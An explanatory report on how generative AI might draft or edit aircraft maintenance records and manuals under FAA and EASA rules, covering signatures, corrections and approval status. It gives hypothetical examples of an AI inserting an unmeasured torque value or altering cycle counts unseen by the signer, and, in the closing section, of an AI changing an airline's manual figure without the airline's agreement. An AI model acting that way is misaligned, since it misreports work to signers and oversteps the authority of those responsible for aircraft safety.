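# Generative AI Editing Aircraft Maintenance Records and Technical Manuals

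## Maintenance records, manuals and the people who may change them

Aircraft maintenance is the inspection, repair, overhaul, replacement and modification that keeps an aircraft fit to fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates it in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and national authorities regulate it in the European Union. The aim under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1321/2014* (2014) is continuing airworthiness, which means that an aircraft should comply with the rules in force and be in a condition for safe operation at any time in its life. Regulators therefore require maintenance workers to follow written instructions and record what they did in writing. Researchers and companies have begun applying generative AI to both kinds of document. Whether it could safely edit them depends on what each document is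 for and who is responsible for it.

### Records and maintenance data

A maintenance record is the signed evidence that someone did particular work on a particular aircraft or part. Maintenance data are the instructions and limits that technicians must follow, such as manuals and task cards. eCFR's *Part 43*, the US government's online text of the maintenance rules, requires anyone maintaining an aircraft to use the methods in the manufacturer's current manual, or others acceptable to the FAA. The record entry may describe the work just by referring to the instructions used. A reader can then tell little about the work without the edition of the manual that was in force that day.

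Suppose a manufacturer edits its maintenance manual to raise the torque (twisting force) for tightening one landing gear bolt from 40 to 45 newton metres. The new value applies only to aircraft from serial number 101 on.

If that restriction is missing from the published page, every technician who follows the manual on aircraft 1 to 100 will tighten the bolt beyond the value its designers chose. Their records will correctly show that they did the job as instructed.

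A false record does a different kind of damage. Suppose the technician on aircraft 120 stops at 40, and software editing the entry fills in 45. Only one bolt is wrong, but anyone who reads the record will believe it is right and have no reason to check. This matters most where the record is the main way to know a part's condition. Under US rules, a life-limited part is one with a mandatory replacement limit, and one permitted way to control it after removal is to keep a record of its part number, serial number and accumulated use. If an edit swaps two digits, so that 18,400 cycles become 14,800 (a cycle is usually one flight), the next owner could run the part 3,600 cycles past its limit.

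A record can also do harm by leaving out information, even if everything in it is true. EASA's *Part-145*, a page of official answers for maintenance organisations, discusses blend-out repairs, in which a technician smooths away damage by removing a little metal. EASA says the entry should not only state that the repair followed the manual but also give the dimensions of the damage and of the material removed or remaining. Whoever finds new damage in the same place will need those figures to judge whether the new damage is allowable. An AI asked to make the entry more concise might well delete them.

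Errors in manuals and maintenance records can also compound. When a manufacturer discovers that a manual gave the wrong torque, operators search their records for the affected aircraft, and they may miss one if its record has been altered.

### The main documents

The aircraft maintenance manual contains the manufacturer's instructions for removing, installing, adjusting, testing, inspecting and cleaning the aircraft's parts. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes the numbering scheme that manuals commonly share. Three pairs of digits identify the system, subsystem and unit, and separate blocks of pages cover topics such as troubleshooting, servicing, and removal and installation. Landing gear is chapter 32, so the invented torque value would appear there.

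The component maintenance manual covers a single piece of equipment, such as a pump, usually after it has been removed from the aircraft and sent to a workshop. If the manual sets out an overhaul process, a European workshop must follow it in full before labelling the component "overhauled", and according to EASA it cannot use the aircraft's manual instead. The structural repair manual gives the damage limits and allowed repairs for the airframe. The illustrated parts catalogue identifies parts and shows how they fit together, but technicians should always use the maintenance manual to remove and install them, according to *Aircraft Illustrated Parts Catalogue (IPC) Considerations*, a guide from the training firm Sofema Online.

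A service bulletin is a manufacturer's notice of an inspection, repair or modification for aircraft already in service. An airworthiness directive is a regulator's legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition, and regulators often use one to make a bulletin's instructions compulsory. A task card is a worksheet taken from the manual for one job, with steps that the technician signs. It starts out as maintenance data and becomes part of the record once signed. A logbook is the running history of an aircraft, engine or propeller.

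In law, instructions for continued airworthiness are the maintenance instructions that the holder of a design approval must supply with the aircraft, engine or part. They include the airworthiness limitations, which are mandatory life limits and inspections.

Ha and colleagues cite an earlier study in which work on a single connector in the Airbus A320's anti-skid system required 62 manual sections and 11 other documents. They also cite estimates that technicians spend 20 to 40 percent of their time looking for or consulting maintenance information. Even the manual for the Cessna 172, a four-seat light aeroplane, runs to 961 pages. People understandably want software to help with this, but an edit to one page could leave a related page out of date.

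### Who writes, checks and signs

The manufacturer usually holds the design approval, and its engineers and technical writers produce most of the maintenance data. The operator, such as an airline, flies the aircraft and must keep it airworthy. FAA's *AC 120-16F* (2012), guidance on airline maintenance programmes, tells operators to ensure that everyone who works on their aircraft follows "your manual and your program". An airline may therefore have its own manual, and the invented torque edit would have to reach that manual and its task cards before it reached a technician.

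A repair station is a company with a certificate to do maintenance; its European counterpart is an approved maintenance organisation. The technician does the physical work. US rules also allow someone without a certificate to do it if a certificated mechanic or repairman personally observes as much of the work as necessary and is available in person for questions. "Inspector" can mean either an employee who checks a colleague's work or a government official who oversees the company. The regulator writes rules, certifies people and companies, and approves some of the documents.

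Technicians write maintenance records but cannot change the manual. A technician who thinks the figure 45 in the manual is a misprint sends the publisher a change request, which is a user's report that a manual is wrong, incomplete or unclear.

Maintenance ends with a release to service, a signed statement that the work was done properly and the aircraft or part may go back into use. US rules call this approval for return to service. The signature in the maintenance record is itself the approval, and it covers only the work performed. Certificated mechanics, repair stations and airlines may give this approval. Manufacturers may give it for certain work of their own, and some repairmen and pilots may give it in narrower cases. European law calls the people who release aircraft or parts certifying staff, and they need not be the people who did the work. For example, when a specialist tests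 an aircraft's structure for hidden flaws, the specialist signs off the inspection and a licensed colleague releases the aircraft.

Those who may change maintenance records and manuals are all people or organisations. The FAA's *Electronic Signatures, Electronic Recordkeeping, and Electronic Manuals*, draft guidance for companies that keep their documents on computers, defines a signature as a mark made by an individual and adds that it should be traceable to that individual. An AI could therefore write the text of a record, but a person has to sign it.

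### Approved, accepted and effective

"Approved" means that the regulator, or someone it has authorised, has formally agreed to the content. "Accepted" is a weaker status without formal approval, and American usage divides it further. *General Technical Administrative* (2020), the FAA's instructions for its inspectors, defines an item as "accepted by" the FAA when someone has submitted it for review before use and the agency has no objection, which it may show by letter or by taking no action. Many rules require only that a method be "acceptable to" the FAA. The agency does not normally assess such a method before use, but the person using it must be able to point to a recognised standard or some other reasonable basis for it. For example, the FAA considers it unacceptable to tighten a bolt by "feel" but acceptable to use a calibrated torque wrench to reach the required value.

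The FAA's *Meaning of the Terms “Acceptable to” and “Accepted by”* (2017) acknowledged that the agency's own guidance had used the terms inconsistently and caused confusion.

A single manual can contain both FAA-accepted and FAA-approved text. *FSDO Information*, a newsletter from the FAA's Kansas City office, lists the manufacturer's current maintenance manual as an example of accepted data. But rules for large aeroplanes, reproduced by CustomsMobile, require the airworthiness limitations section to carry a prominent statement that it is FAA-approved. The formal status of a number therefore depends partly on which section it is in, and a human or AI editor has to know that status before changing the number.

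An instruction's effectivity states which individual aircraft or parts it applies to. In the torque edit, it is the phrase "from serial number 101 on". Two aircraft of the same model can need different torque values, perhaps because the manufacturer changed a part after building the first. If an edit gives the correct value but misstates its effectivity, someone will still get the wrong torque for their aircraft.

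### How a language model produces text

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to generate new text. It works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words and numbers. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for each token that might come next; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in existing text, then train it further to produce answers that people find useful. The sentence "Tighten the bolt to 45 newton metres" reads just as well with 40 or 54. If most manuals in the training text give 40 for similar bolts, the model may rate 40 as most likely even if the drawing for this bolt specifies 45. Nothing in the process checks the number against the drawing, so a fluent sentence can be false. Developers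 reduce the problem by adding relevant pages to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This makes the correct number much more likely, but the model still generates its answer token by token, so it is not guaranteed to copy the number exactly.

Fluency also makes such errors hard to measure. Ha and colleagues gave a model pages from the Cessna manual and reported that its answers had 87.20% semantic similarity to reference answers, a computed score of how close two texts are in meaning. Two instructions that differ only in a number, 40 in one and 45 in the other, would probably score as very similar, even though one of them would give a technician the wrong value.

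### What an AI might do, from least to most consequential

The tasks people might give an AI differ greatly in how much harm one unnoticed error could do. An error in finding a passage could do the least, because the search changes no document. In Ha and colleagues' test of 400 questions, their search tool scored 93.37% on a measure of how often the right page appears among the first five results. When the tool returns the wrong page, the technician still sees a real page with its own heading and effectivity, and has a fair chance of noticing the mistake. That protection weakens if the tool writes an answer and the technician works from it alone.

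Drafting a record entry ranks next. The draft might include a step nobody performed or leave out a measurement. Such a mistake usually affects one aircraft or part, and the person who did the work can read the draft before signing it. The ranking is approximate here, because a wrong cycle count on a life-limited part could easily do more harm than a clumsy rewording in a manual.

Correcting the wording of maintenance data ranks above writing a record, though it sounds milder, because the correction reaches every aircraft in the instruction's effectivity. Changing "must" to "may" turns a requirement into an option, and the FAA's *8110.117A* (2014), an order on reviewing service bulletins, lists mandatory versus flexible language among the points the agency's engineers should look at. Changing vocabulary is also risky. Ha and colleagues note that one manufacturer may call a part a "washer"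 where another calls it a "spacer". An AI told to make the terms consistent could merge two names that refer to different parts in a given manual.

Changing a technical value is even more dangerous. These values include torques, wear limits, inspection intervals, part numbers and effectivity. A reader can often spot a garbled sentence, but a wrong number such as "45" can look normal, and checking it requires the engineering source. The potential harm depends on the job. European law defines a critical maintenance task as one where an error in assembling or disturbing a part could directly endanger flight safety, and work on a landing gear bolt could well qualify.

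The highest level of permission is to release a change, which here means publishing it so that technicians must work to it (releasing an aircraft to service is a separate act). Until then, the AI's draft can remain a proposed edit, which has no effect until an authorised person approves it. An AI with permission to publish could give a wrong torque value to every technician working on the fleet before anyone had checked it against the drawing.

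## What a maintenance record must contain, and how it is signed and corrected

An ordinary maintenance record in the United States can be very short. Section 43.9 of the federal aviation rules (eCFR, *Content, form, and disposition of maintenance, preventive maintenance, rebuilding, and alteration records*, as of June 2026) requires the completion date, a description of the work or a reference to acceptable data, and the name of the person who did the work if someone else signs. If the work was satisfactory, the person approving it adds their signature, certificate number and kind of certificate. Major repairs and major alterations also go on a separate form, Form 337.

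For the landing gear bolt on aircraft 120, the entry "Installed bolt per maintenance manual chapter 32, revision 14" would probably be enough, with the date and the signer's details. It doesn't need to include the torque. A language model writing up the same job might add that the technician "tightened the bolt to 45 newton metres and found no damage". That sounds more professional, but it makes the signer responsible for two more claims. Extra detail is often useful, as with the blend-out dimensions that EASA wants recorded, but only if somebody took the measurement. A drafting tool should leave the torque blank until the technician enters a reading.

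Section 43.11 covers most inspections of aircraft outside the airlines. The inspector records the type and extent of the inspection, the date, the aircraft's total time in service and the same signature details. The entry must also state either that the aircraft is airworthy or that the owner has received a list of its defects. The rule gives model wording but allows similar statements, so an AI polishing the sentence could change its meaning. For example, it could replace "determined to be in airworthy condition" with "no significant defects found", which sounds similar but doesn't state that the aircraft is airworthy.

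Airlines follow section 121.380 instead. They must keep records showing that each release of an aircraft met all the requirements, along with up-to-date records such as the current status of life-limited parts. Repair stations follow section 145.219, which requires them to keep records in English that show compliance with part 43, in a format acceptable to the FAA. They must also give the owner or operator a copy of the maintenance release.

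### European rules and retention periods

The European rules divide the same job among several organisations. Under point 145.A.50, certifying staff issue the release to service after verifying that the organisation properly carried out the work ordered. Point 145.A.55 requires the maintenance organisation to keep the details of the work and pass the operator the records it needs. Under M.A.305, the release must be entered in the aircraft's record system within 30 days. CAMO.A.220 requires the organisation that manages an aircraft's continuing airworthiness, often a department of the airline, to protect its records from damage, alteration and theft.

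| Rule | Who keeps the record | How long |
|---|---|---|
| 91.417, descriptions of work | US owner or operator | Until other work repeats or supersedes it, or for one year |
| 91.417, status of the aircraft and its parts | US owner or operator | Indefinitely; the records pass to the buyer with the aircraft |
| 121.380 | US airline | Much as in 91.417, but records of the last complete overhaul stay until an equivalent overhaul |
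| 145.219 | US repair station | At least two years after approval for return to service |
| 145.A.55 | European maintenance organisation | Three years after release |
| M.A.305 | European owner or operator | Generally at least 36 months; for a life-limited part, until 36 months after it permanently leaves service |

eCFR's *Maintenance records* lists in full the status records in section 91.417, which include the total time on the airframe and engines, the time since overhaul, and how and when the owner complied with each airworthiness directive. An owner may discard the description of a routine job after a year, but a wrong cycle count for a life-limited part can stay in the records for decades longer, because each new total is calculated from the last. An AI that both drafts the description and updates the cycle count is therefore doing two jobs with very different consequences.

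The US text may change slightly on 11 January 2027, when a maintenance rule reported in Comoglio's *FAA Final Rule Opens New Inspection Options for Single-Engine Turbines* (2026) takes effect. The proposal behind it, FAA's *Inspection Programs for Single-Engine Turbine-Powered Airplanes and Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), covered parts 91 and 145 but not parts 43 or 121. Anyone building the retention periods into software should recheck sections 91.417 and 145.219 on that date.

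### False entries and honest mistakes

*Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025), an FAA final rule, removed section 43.12, which prohibited false maintenance records, on 3 November 2025. It also removed section 145.12, the counterpart for repair stations. The prohibition is now in part 3, where it applies across most of the aviation rules. In December 2025 the FAA issued a correction because it had deleted three sections by mistake, in parts 120, 142 and 413. The correction did not restore section 43.12.

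The prohibition on falsification now covers 34 more parts of the regulations, according to *Falsification rulemaking*, a note from AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots. The Aeronautical Repair Station Association's initial reading was that the substance did not change for maintenance staff.

The new section 3.403 prohibits fraudulent or intentionally false statements in any document that someone keeps, makes or uses to show compliance. It also prohibits altering such a document for a fraudulent purpose, or knowingly omitting a material fact. The FAA takes its test of intent from court decisions. A statement is intentionally false if it is untrue, it concerns a material fact, and the person making it knew it was untrue. Fraud also requires that the person intended to deceive and that someone acted in reliance on the statement. The FAA can revoke the person's certificate or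 impose a civil penalty.

The technician on aircraft 120 who stopped at 40 might read an AI draft that gives 45, miss the error and sign in good faith. The statement is false and surely material, but the technician did not know it was in the record, so signing it should fall outside section 3.403. The AI cannot be liable instead, because the prohibition applies to persons, and nobody else knew about the wrong number. The aircraft would then have a false record with a genuine signature, although no one had falsified it in the legal sense.

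It would be different if the technician noticed the 45 and signed anyway because correcting the form was slow. The technician would then know that the statement was false, and the FAA would not have to show intent to deceive. *Brett Levanto Explains the FAA’s New Rules on Falsification*, a trade magazine article by ARSA's vice president of operations, lists intent to deceive among the criteria for intentional falsification, but the FAA's own explanation requires it only for fraud.

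A technician who accepts forty AI drafts in a row without reading them would have reason to worry about *Cooper v. NTSB* (2011). In that case, a federal appeals court upheld a falsification finding against a pilot who said he had not carefully read a question on a medical application. The court treated wilful disregard for the truth as enough to support the finding, though the case did not involve a maintenance entry.

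The prohibition extends to anyone who causes a false statement. If a manager knows that the drafting tool inserts the manual's torque value whether or not anyone measured the torque, and leaves the tool on, that manager could be in more legal trouble than the technicians who sign.

The FAA's 2024 draft was harsher, and would have made a material incorrect statement a violation in itself, even if the person making it didn't know it was wrong. Seven industry groups objected that this would punish honest mistakes and discourage people from reporting safety problems. The FAA agreed to change the draft, and section 3.405 now lets it suspend, modify or withdraw an approval, certificate or similar permission if an incorrect statement was material to it. For example, if an airline got an AI drafting tool accepted using test results that later proved wrong, the FAA could presumably withdraw the acceptance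 without accusing anyone of lying.

An honest mistake can still break other rules. Section 43.9 requires a description of the work performed and makes no exception for a signer who believed a wrong description. The signer also remains the person who approved the aircraft or part for return to service. This responsibility is hardest to meet when a supervisor signs for a technician's work using an entry that an AI compiled from the technician's spoken notes. The supervisor may not have seen the work done and so cannot correct the draft from memory.

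### What makes an electronic signature valid

The FAA's main guidance on signing records by computer is Advisory Circular 120-78B, dated 11 December 2024. An advisory circular describes one acceptable way to comply with the rules, and a company may use another. Chapter 2 lists eight elements of a valid electronic signature. None mentions AI, but each fairly directly affects a company that lets an AI draft its entries.

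| Element in the FAA's list | Consequence for an AI-drafted entry |
|---|---|
| The signature is unique to the signer | A team cannot share one signature for all its AI-assisted entries |
| The system can identify and authenticate a particular person | The login must establish who signed, whatever wrote the text |
| The signer has sole control of the signature | The AI must not hold the signer's password or cryptographic key |
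| A person signs with the intent to sign | Accepting the AI's wording must be a separate step from signing the record |
| The signature results from the signer's deliberate action | The software cannot sign automatically when a job closes |
| The signer cannot deny having signed | "The AI wrote it" may explain an error, but it does not undo the signature |
| The signature is permanent, and the information cannot change without a new one | Even an AI's spelling correction after signing needs a new signature |
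| Nobody can edit the document once someone has signed it | The AI must lose its ability to change the text at the moment of signing |

The last element seems to ban all changes, while the one before it seems to allow them with a new signature. Both can hold if every change becomes a new entry and the old entry stays as it was, which is how the FAA describes corrections elsewhere in the chapter.

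Some systems enforce this with cryptography. The technician has a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone can have the matching public key. When the technician signs, software combines the private key with the contents of the record to produce a signature. A reader's software uses the public key to check that the signature belongs to exactly that text. If someone changes 40 to 45 afterwards, the check fails. A trusted organisation called a certificate authority vouches that the public key belongs to the named technician.

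The FAA considers digital signatures typically the most secure electronic signatures. They prove who signed which text, but not that the text was true. If the AI's draft contained the incorrect value 45 when the technician signed it, the cryptography will protect that value from undetected changes.

According to the FAA, a company's electronic signing process should identify the information that the signature covers, let the signer review it first, and apply the signature only to what the signer can review. This may be the chapter's most important guidance for AI drafting, because the software can easily generate more than it displays.

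Suppose an AI writes a full page but shows the technician only a three-line summary with a button marked "Sign". Under the guidance, the signature should cover only those three lines, unless the technician can open the full page before signing. Or suppose the technician sees the text of the entry, but not that the AI is also changing the cycle count in a linked database from 18,400 to 14,800. The technician has not vouched for the new count, though another mechanic might reasonably assume so. The simplest remedy is to show every field that will change next to its old value, though a busy technician may still miss a wrong digit.

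### Changes to the recordkeeping software

Under Chapter 3 of the circular, an electronic record should be at least as accurate and accessible as a paper one, and the system that holds it should prevent anyone from altering it without authenticating again. The FAA also wants companies to audit their systems regularly, for example once or twice a year, and to verify that the records are still accurate.

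A company should track revisions to its recordkeeping software and notify its local FAA office when a revision affects data quality or how people enter, display or access records. For airlines and certain other operators, a revision control process is a condition of A025, the paragraph of their operations specifications in which the FAA authorises electronic signatures, records and manuals. The company's procedures should also state when it will submit system revisions to the FAA before using them.

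Adding an AI that drafts entries clearly affects record entry. Replacing its language model with a newer one probably does too, even if the interface looks the same. For example, the old model might have left the torque blank when the technician gave no reading, while the new one fills in 45 from the manual. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers could make that change without the airline installing anything. The airline cannot report a revision it does not know about, so it would need a contract that requires the supplier to announce model changes in advance.

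The same chapter is also relevant to using AI to convert old paper logbooks to electronic records. The FAA wants companies to preserve the continuity and integrity of data when they move it between systems. It defines data verification as comparing electronic records with their source documents, either systematically or at random. Random checks may be adequate for ordinary typing errors. But a language model can also produce a plausible entry where the handwriting is illegible, so comparing every figure with the paper would be wiser for life-limited parts.

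### The dispute over repair stations

Whether a repair station needs the FAA's agreement before using such a system is disputed. The December 2024 circular required repair stations to obtain A025. The FAA's *N 8900.726* (2024), a notice of the same date, directed the agency's inspectors to the updated A025 policy. The FAA has since drafted a revision, Change 1, that would drop the A025 requirement for repair stations and for schools that train maintenance technicians. Comments closed on 26 February 2026, according to the FAA's *Clearance Record*, the form for submitting them.

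The draft still includes repair stations among the companies whose electronic systems need FAA "acceptance". A paragraph in chapter 2, which the draft leaves unchanged, also allows electronic signatures on a repair station's required records only if the recordkeeping system is approved or accepted. The FAA conveys acceptance through A025, so the draft appears to require repair stations to obtain acceptance while removing the usual way of granting it.

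*Comments on Draft Advisory Circular 120-78B* (2026), a joint letter from ARSA and the Aircraft Electronics Association (AEA), objects that this creates a duty the law does not contain. The associations argue that parts 43 and 145 treat paper and computer records alike, and that the FAA recognised this when it rewrote the repair station rules in 2001. They also point out that part 145 asks for a format "acceptable to" the FAA, not one "accepted by" it, which would involve review before use.

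ARSA and AEA also object to a passage about records that depart from the guidance. Under it, the FAA may question the validity of such a record and notify the company in writing, after which it is "incumbent upon" the company to correct the problem. Both associations want the FAA to delete the passage and to state that no one may use the circular to require approval where the regulations do not. They do not object to the technical advice in chapters 2 to 4, which they call valuable.

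The FAA states in a note at the start of the circular that the guidance is not legally binding, that following it is voluntary, and that the government will not use it as a separate basis for enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with telling companies that they "will require" an accepted system.

The associations seem to have the better argument on the wording of the regulations. But they overreach in complaining that the draft ignores the E-Sign Act, the federal law on electronic signatures, because the FAA cites that law in chapter 1 and quotes its definition of a signature in chapter 2. Their complaint that the draft ignores the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires agencies to distinguish voluntary submissions from mandatory ones, is stronger.

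ARSA's *Preventing Baseless Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, the association's public account of the dispute, still reported no FAA decision on 22 November 2026. The FAA did issue a related document, AC 43-9D, its general circular on maintenance records, on 30 April, according to ARSA's list of new FAA publications, *Final Documents/Your Two Cents* (2026). The draft, FAA's *AC 43-9D*, replaced an edition from 1998.

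Under the December 2024 text, a repair station that wants to add AI drafting would have to go through A025 first. ARSA and AEA would instead let it start using the tool once it was satisfied that its records met the regulations, though it would still have to convince an inspector who doubted them. A cautious repair station would probably show the FAA the tool first anyway, because a delay would be much better than an argument about whether several thousand signed records were valid.

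### Correcting a wrong part number

Suppose a repair station replaces the landing gear bolt on aircraft 120. Aircraft from serial number 101 on take a newer bolt, part number 7301-2, which is why their torque is 45 newton metres. The AI drafts the entry using earlier records, most of them for older aircraft, and writes 7301-1. The technician misses the error and signs. Three weeks later, a storekeeper notices the entry does not match the part that left the stockroom.

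Somebody first has to find out which bolt is on the aircraft. If it is 7301-1, the record is right but the aircraft has the wrong part, and editing the record won't fix that. The stockroom's paperwork may settle the question, but if there is any doubt, someone should look at the bolt. Asking the AI to work it out from the records would be circular, because the records are in doubt.

If the aircraft has the correct bolt, only the record needs correcting. The FAA advises companies to have a way to correct properly signed records that contain wrong information. An authorised person should write a superseding entry, which replaces the old one, rather than open the old entry and change the last digit. The system should then treat the old signature as invalid.

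This has an awkward consequence. The old signature covered the whole job as well as the part number. If the new entry reads only "part number should be 7301-2", arguably no valid signature remains for the rest of the work. It is safer to repeat everything that section 43.9 requires:

> Supersedes entry 2216, which gave the bolt's part number as 7301-1 in error. Installed left main landing gear bolt, part number 7301-2, per maintenance manual chapter 32, revision 14. Work completed 3 March. Part number confirmed by inspection of the bolt on 24 March. Entry corrected 24 March.

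The signature, certificate number and kind of certificate follow. The entry needs both dates because the technician did the work on 3 March but signed this text on 24 March. Backdating the correction to make the file look tidy would put a knowingly false statement in the record, which section 3.403 prohibits.

The technician who did the job would normally sign for it. If that technician has left the company, nobody else may use their signature, and the FAA expects the record system to prevent it. Suppose the technician tightened a bolt three weeks ago. A colleague can read the number on the bolt but doesn't know firsthand how tight it was then, so the colleague might have to check the torque again before approving the whole job.

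European rules lead to much the same procedure. M.A.305 requires any correction to show the original entry clearly, so a system that overwrites the old part number would not comply. Keeping both versions also helps investigators. If the file shows only the corrected number, no one can tell why a technician who consulted it the week before the correction thought the aircraft had the older bolt.

That technician may already have acted on the error. Anyone who looked up 7301-1 would have found a torque of 40, so the repair station should send the corrected entry to the operator and ask whether someone has worked on the bolt since. It should also search the other entries the AI drafted for aircraft from serial number 101 on, because the AI may have repeated the mistake. An AI could reasonably help with that search and even draft the superseding entries, but a person would still need to confirm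 the part on each aircraft and sign each entry.

### The missing record of the 737-9 door plug

A maintenance record can be corrected only if someone made an entry in the first place. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused emergency exit, blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a Boeing 737-9, as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the four bolts meant to stop the plug from moving had been missing since before Boeing delivered the aircraft.

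Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that a supplier's staff could replace damaged rivets beside it. Nobody created the removal record that Boeing's procedures required, which would have prompted an inspection when the workers closed the plug. Investigators could not establish who had opened the plug, and part of their evidence that the bolts were missing came from a photograph employees had exchanged while discussing other work. In its final report in 2025, the NTSB blamed Boeing's failure to give its factory staff adequate training, guidance and oversight for the removal process.

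This was a production record, made before the aircraft entered service. Section 43.9 did not apply to it, and Advisory Circular 120-78B expressly excludes manufacturers' production records. But a maintenance organisation can lose track of a part in the same way if a technician removes it to reach something else and records only the main job.

An AI that drafts entries from existing paperwork would not necessarily have helped. Boeing had documented the rivet repair, and a model could have summarised that file fluently and accurately without mentioning the plug. A more useful tool would compare the repair with the aircraft's layout, flag that workers could not have reached the rivets with the plug closed, and request the missing removal record. Someone would then have to inspect the bolts. If the software instead added a plausible entry saying that workers had refitted the bolts, it would hide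 the gap in the record, which was the only sign that anything was wrong.

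## Who approves a manual and each change to it

An honest maintenance record can still describe faulty work if the instructions it cites are wrong. The manufacturer begins writing those instructions while it is designing the aircraft, because it needs them to obtain a type certificate, the regulator's approval of the design. A company that later designs a modification, such as a conversion from passenger to cargo use, needs a supplemental type certificate and must supply instructions for its changes.

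### From the design approval to the first delivery

In the US, section 25.1529 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Instructions for Continued Airworthiness*, requires the manufacturer of a large aeroplane to prepare instructions that are "acceptable to the Administrator", which in practice means the FAA. The instructions may be incomplete when the FAA certifies the design if the manufacturer has a programme to finish them by the delivery of the first aeroplane or the issue of a standard airworthiness certificate, whichever comes later.

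That deadline can be tight. For the FAA-sponsored *Human Factors Survey of Aviation Technical Manuals*, Chaparro and Groff (2001) visited five companies that produce manuals. They reported that an untested system would delay a delivery but that unfinished documentation probably would not. Manuals therefore change most in the first years of an aircraft's life, which is probably when an AI editor would make the most changes.

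*Appendix H to Part 25* of the Code of Federal Regulations lists the required contents, including inspection schedules, wear tolerances, troubleshooting advice, and the order and method of removing and replacing parts. The manual must also give all data on structural fasteners, including torque values, so if the landing gear bolt is a structural fastener, a manual that omits its torque is incomplete. The manufacturer must show the FAA how it will distribute later changes, including changes from the makers of the engines and other equipment.

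Section 21.50 of the eCFR, *Instructions for continued airworthiness and manufacturer's maintenance manuals having airworthiness limitations sections*, governs manuals after delivery. It requires the holder of the design approval to give the owner a complete set of instructions, then make changes available to anyone the rules require to follow them. This is a weaker duty than ensuring that every technician has seen each change.

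### Why the FAA approves limitations but only accepts most procedures

Appendix H requires the airworthiness limitations, including the related structural inspection procedures, to be in a separate, clearly distinguishable section. The FAA approves these limitations because they are part of the evidence that the design is safe.

For example, engineers test an airframe for fatigue by putting it through repeated loads that imitate flights. Until they finish the test and the FAA approves a limit based on it, no aircraft of that type may fly more than half the cycles that the test airframe has completed. If the test airframe has reached 40,000 cycles, the limit for aircraft in service is 20,000. Changing that limit to 30,000 would allow flights that the test does not yet support.

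An ordinary procedure is different because there may be several safe ways to do the job. Chaparro and Groff say that the FAA cares more about the intent of a procedure than about exactly how someone carries it out. Manuals also contain far too much text for the agency to approve every line, especially as they vary between airlines. Boeing estimated that all the manual pages it published in 1998 would make a stack about 103,000 feet (31 kilometres) high.

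These are good reasons, but the instructions that need approval aren't always the most dangerous ones to get wrong. A wrong torque in chapter 32 could damage the landing gear, yet the FAA normally only accepts that chapter. The agency does approve the maintenance instructions for electrical wiring, including cleaning methods. Chaparro and Groff also list the structural repair manual among the documents that need direct approval. An AI that guessed an edit's approval status from how dangerous the edit looked would often be wrong.

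Designated engineering representatives, usually engineers outside the government, are among the people the FAA authorises to give approvals. They may approve technical data for a major repair or alteration, according to the FAA's Kansas City newsletter.

### The European system

Point 21.A.7 of the EU's certification rules similarly requires the design approval holder to write the instructions, supply them to owners, and make changes available to known operators of the affected aircraft. According to EASA's *AMC and GM to Part 21* (2021), guidance on complying with those rules, the instructions should include any limitations set during certification, explain how to tell when someone has exceeded them, and include the maintenance that certification showed to be necessary.

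The main difference from the American system is that the EU has made the instructions, including their ordinary text, part of the aircraft's type certificate, according to a regulation reproduced by the legal website Lexploria. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Part 21* cites Delegated Regulation 2021/699, published in April 2021, as the source of the new rules on instructions. Rewording a step in a European manual therefore requires approval, though usually not from EASA itself.

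That is possible because EASA approves design organisations as well as designs. It assesses a company's staff, procedures and internal checks, then lets the company approve certain work itself, including minor design changes. Point 21.A.90C sets similar rules for changes to the instructions that do not result from a design change. Only the design approval holder may make these changes. It may also approve them, under procedures agreed with EASA, if they do not change the airworthiness limitations or require a new demonstration that the design meets the certification rules. Other changes to the instructions go through the process for design changes.

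A simple change can require fairly light checks. In answers published in July 2022, EASA describes a case that needs only preparation, proofreading, checks of technical consistency and, where relevant, feasibility, and approval for release. No compliance verification engineer, the specialist who independently checks a design against the rules, is needed. An AI could help with the first two steps and perhaps with checking technical consistency. Feasibility is harder because someone may need to physically check, for example, whether a wrench fits behind the landing gear leg.

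In comments on the new rules, summarised by EASA, several respondents worried that stronger control by design approval holders would limit their own ability to amend the instructions. Others objected that making the instructions part of the type certificate would make European rules differ from the FAA's. That difference is a practical problem for anyone building an AI editor, because when a manufacturer corrects a sentence in a manual it supplies on both continents, the European copy needs formal approval and the American copy may not. The database would therefore need to record approval separately for each copy.

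### What binds the technician

Section 43.13, eCFR's *Performance rules (general)*, lets technicians use another method acceptable to the FAA. The finished work must leave the aircraft at least equal to its original or properly altered condition. A technician who reaches the bolt with a different but suitable calibrated wrench can probably meet that requirement.

Technicians have much less discretion over airworthiness limitations. Under section 43.16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Airworthiness limitations*, they must follow the limitations section itself, an airline's FAA-approved operations specifications or certain approved inspection programmes, with no general exception for other acceptable methods. If an AI changes "inspect with an ultrasonic probe" to "inspect for cracks" in the limitations section, a technician might think a torch and a mirror are enough.

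eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, the part 121 rules for airline maintenance, makes an airline primarily responsible for its aircraft even when it hires another company to do the work. The contractor must follow the airline's manual for scheduled maintenance, required inspections and work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly. Under section 43.13, the maintenance part of that manual is considered acceptable unless the FAA has notified the airline otherwise.

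Section 145.109, *Equipment, materials, and data requirements* in the eCFR, also requires a repair station to keep the manufacturer's instructions and other relevant data current and accessible while it works. The manufacturer's instructions can differ from the airline's manual. Suppose the manufacturer publishes the new torque of 45 newton metres, but the airline takes two weeks to add it to its own manual. During those two weeks, a repair station working on aircraft 120 has 45 in the manufacturer's instructions and 40 in the airline's manual. It must follow the airline's manual for the contract work, although 40 is wrong for the newer bolt.

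The sensible course is to stop and ask the airline. An AI that noticed the mismatch would be very useful, but if it changed the airline's figure to 45 by itself, it would be editing the manual without the airline's agreement. The airline might have had a reason to wait, such as needing to ask the manufacturer which aircraft have the newer bolt.

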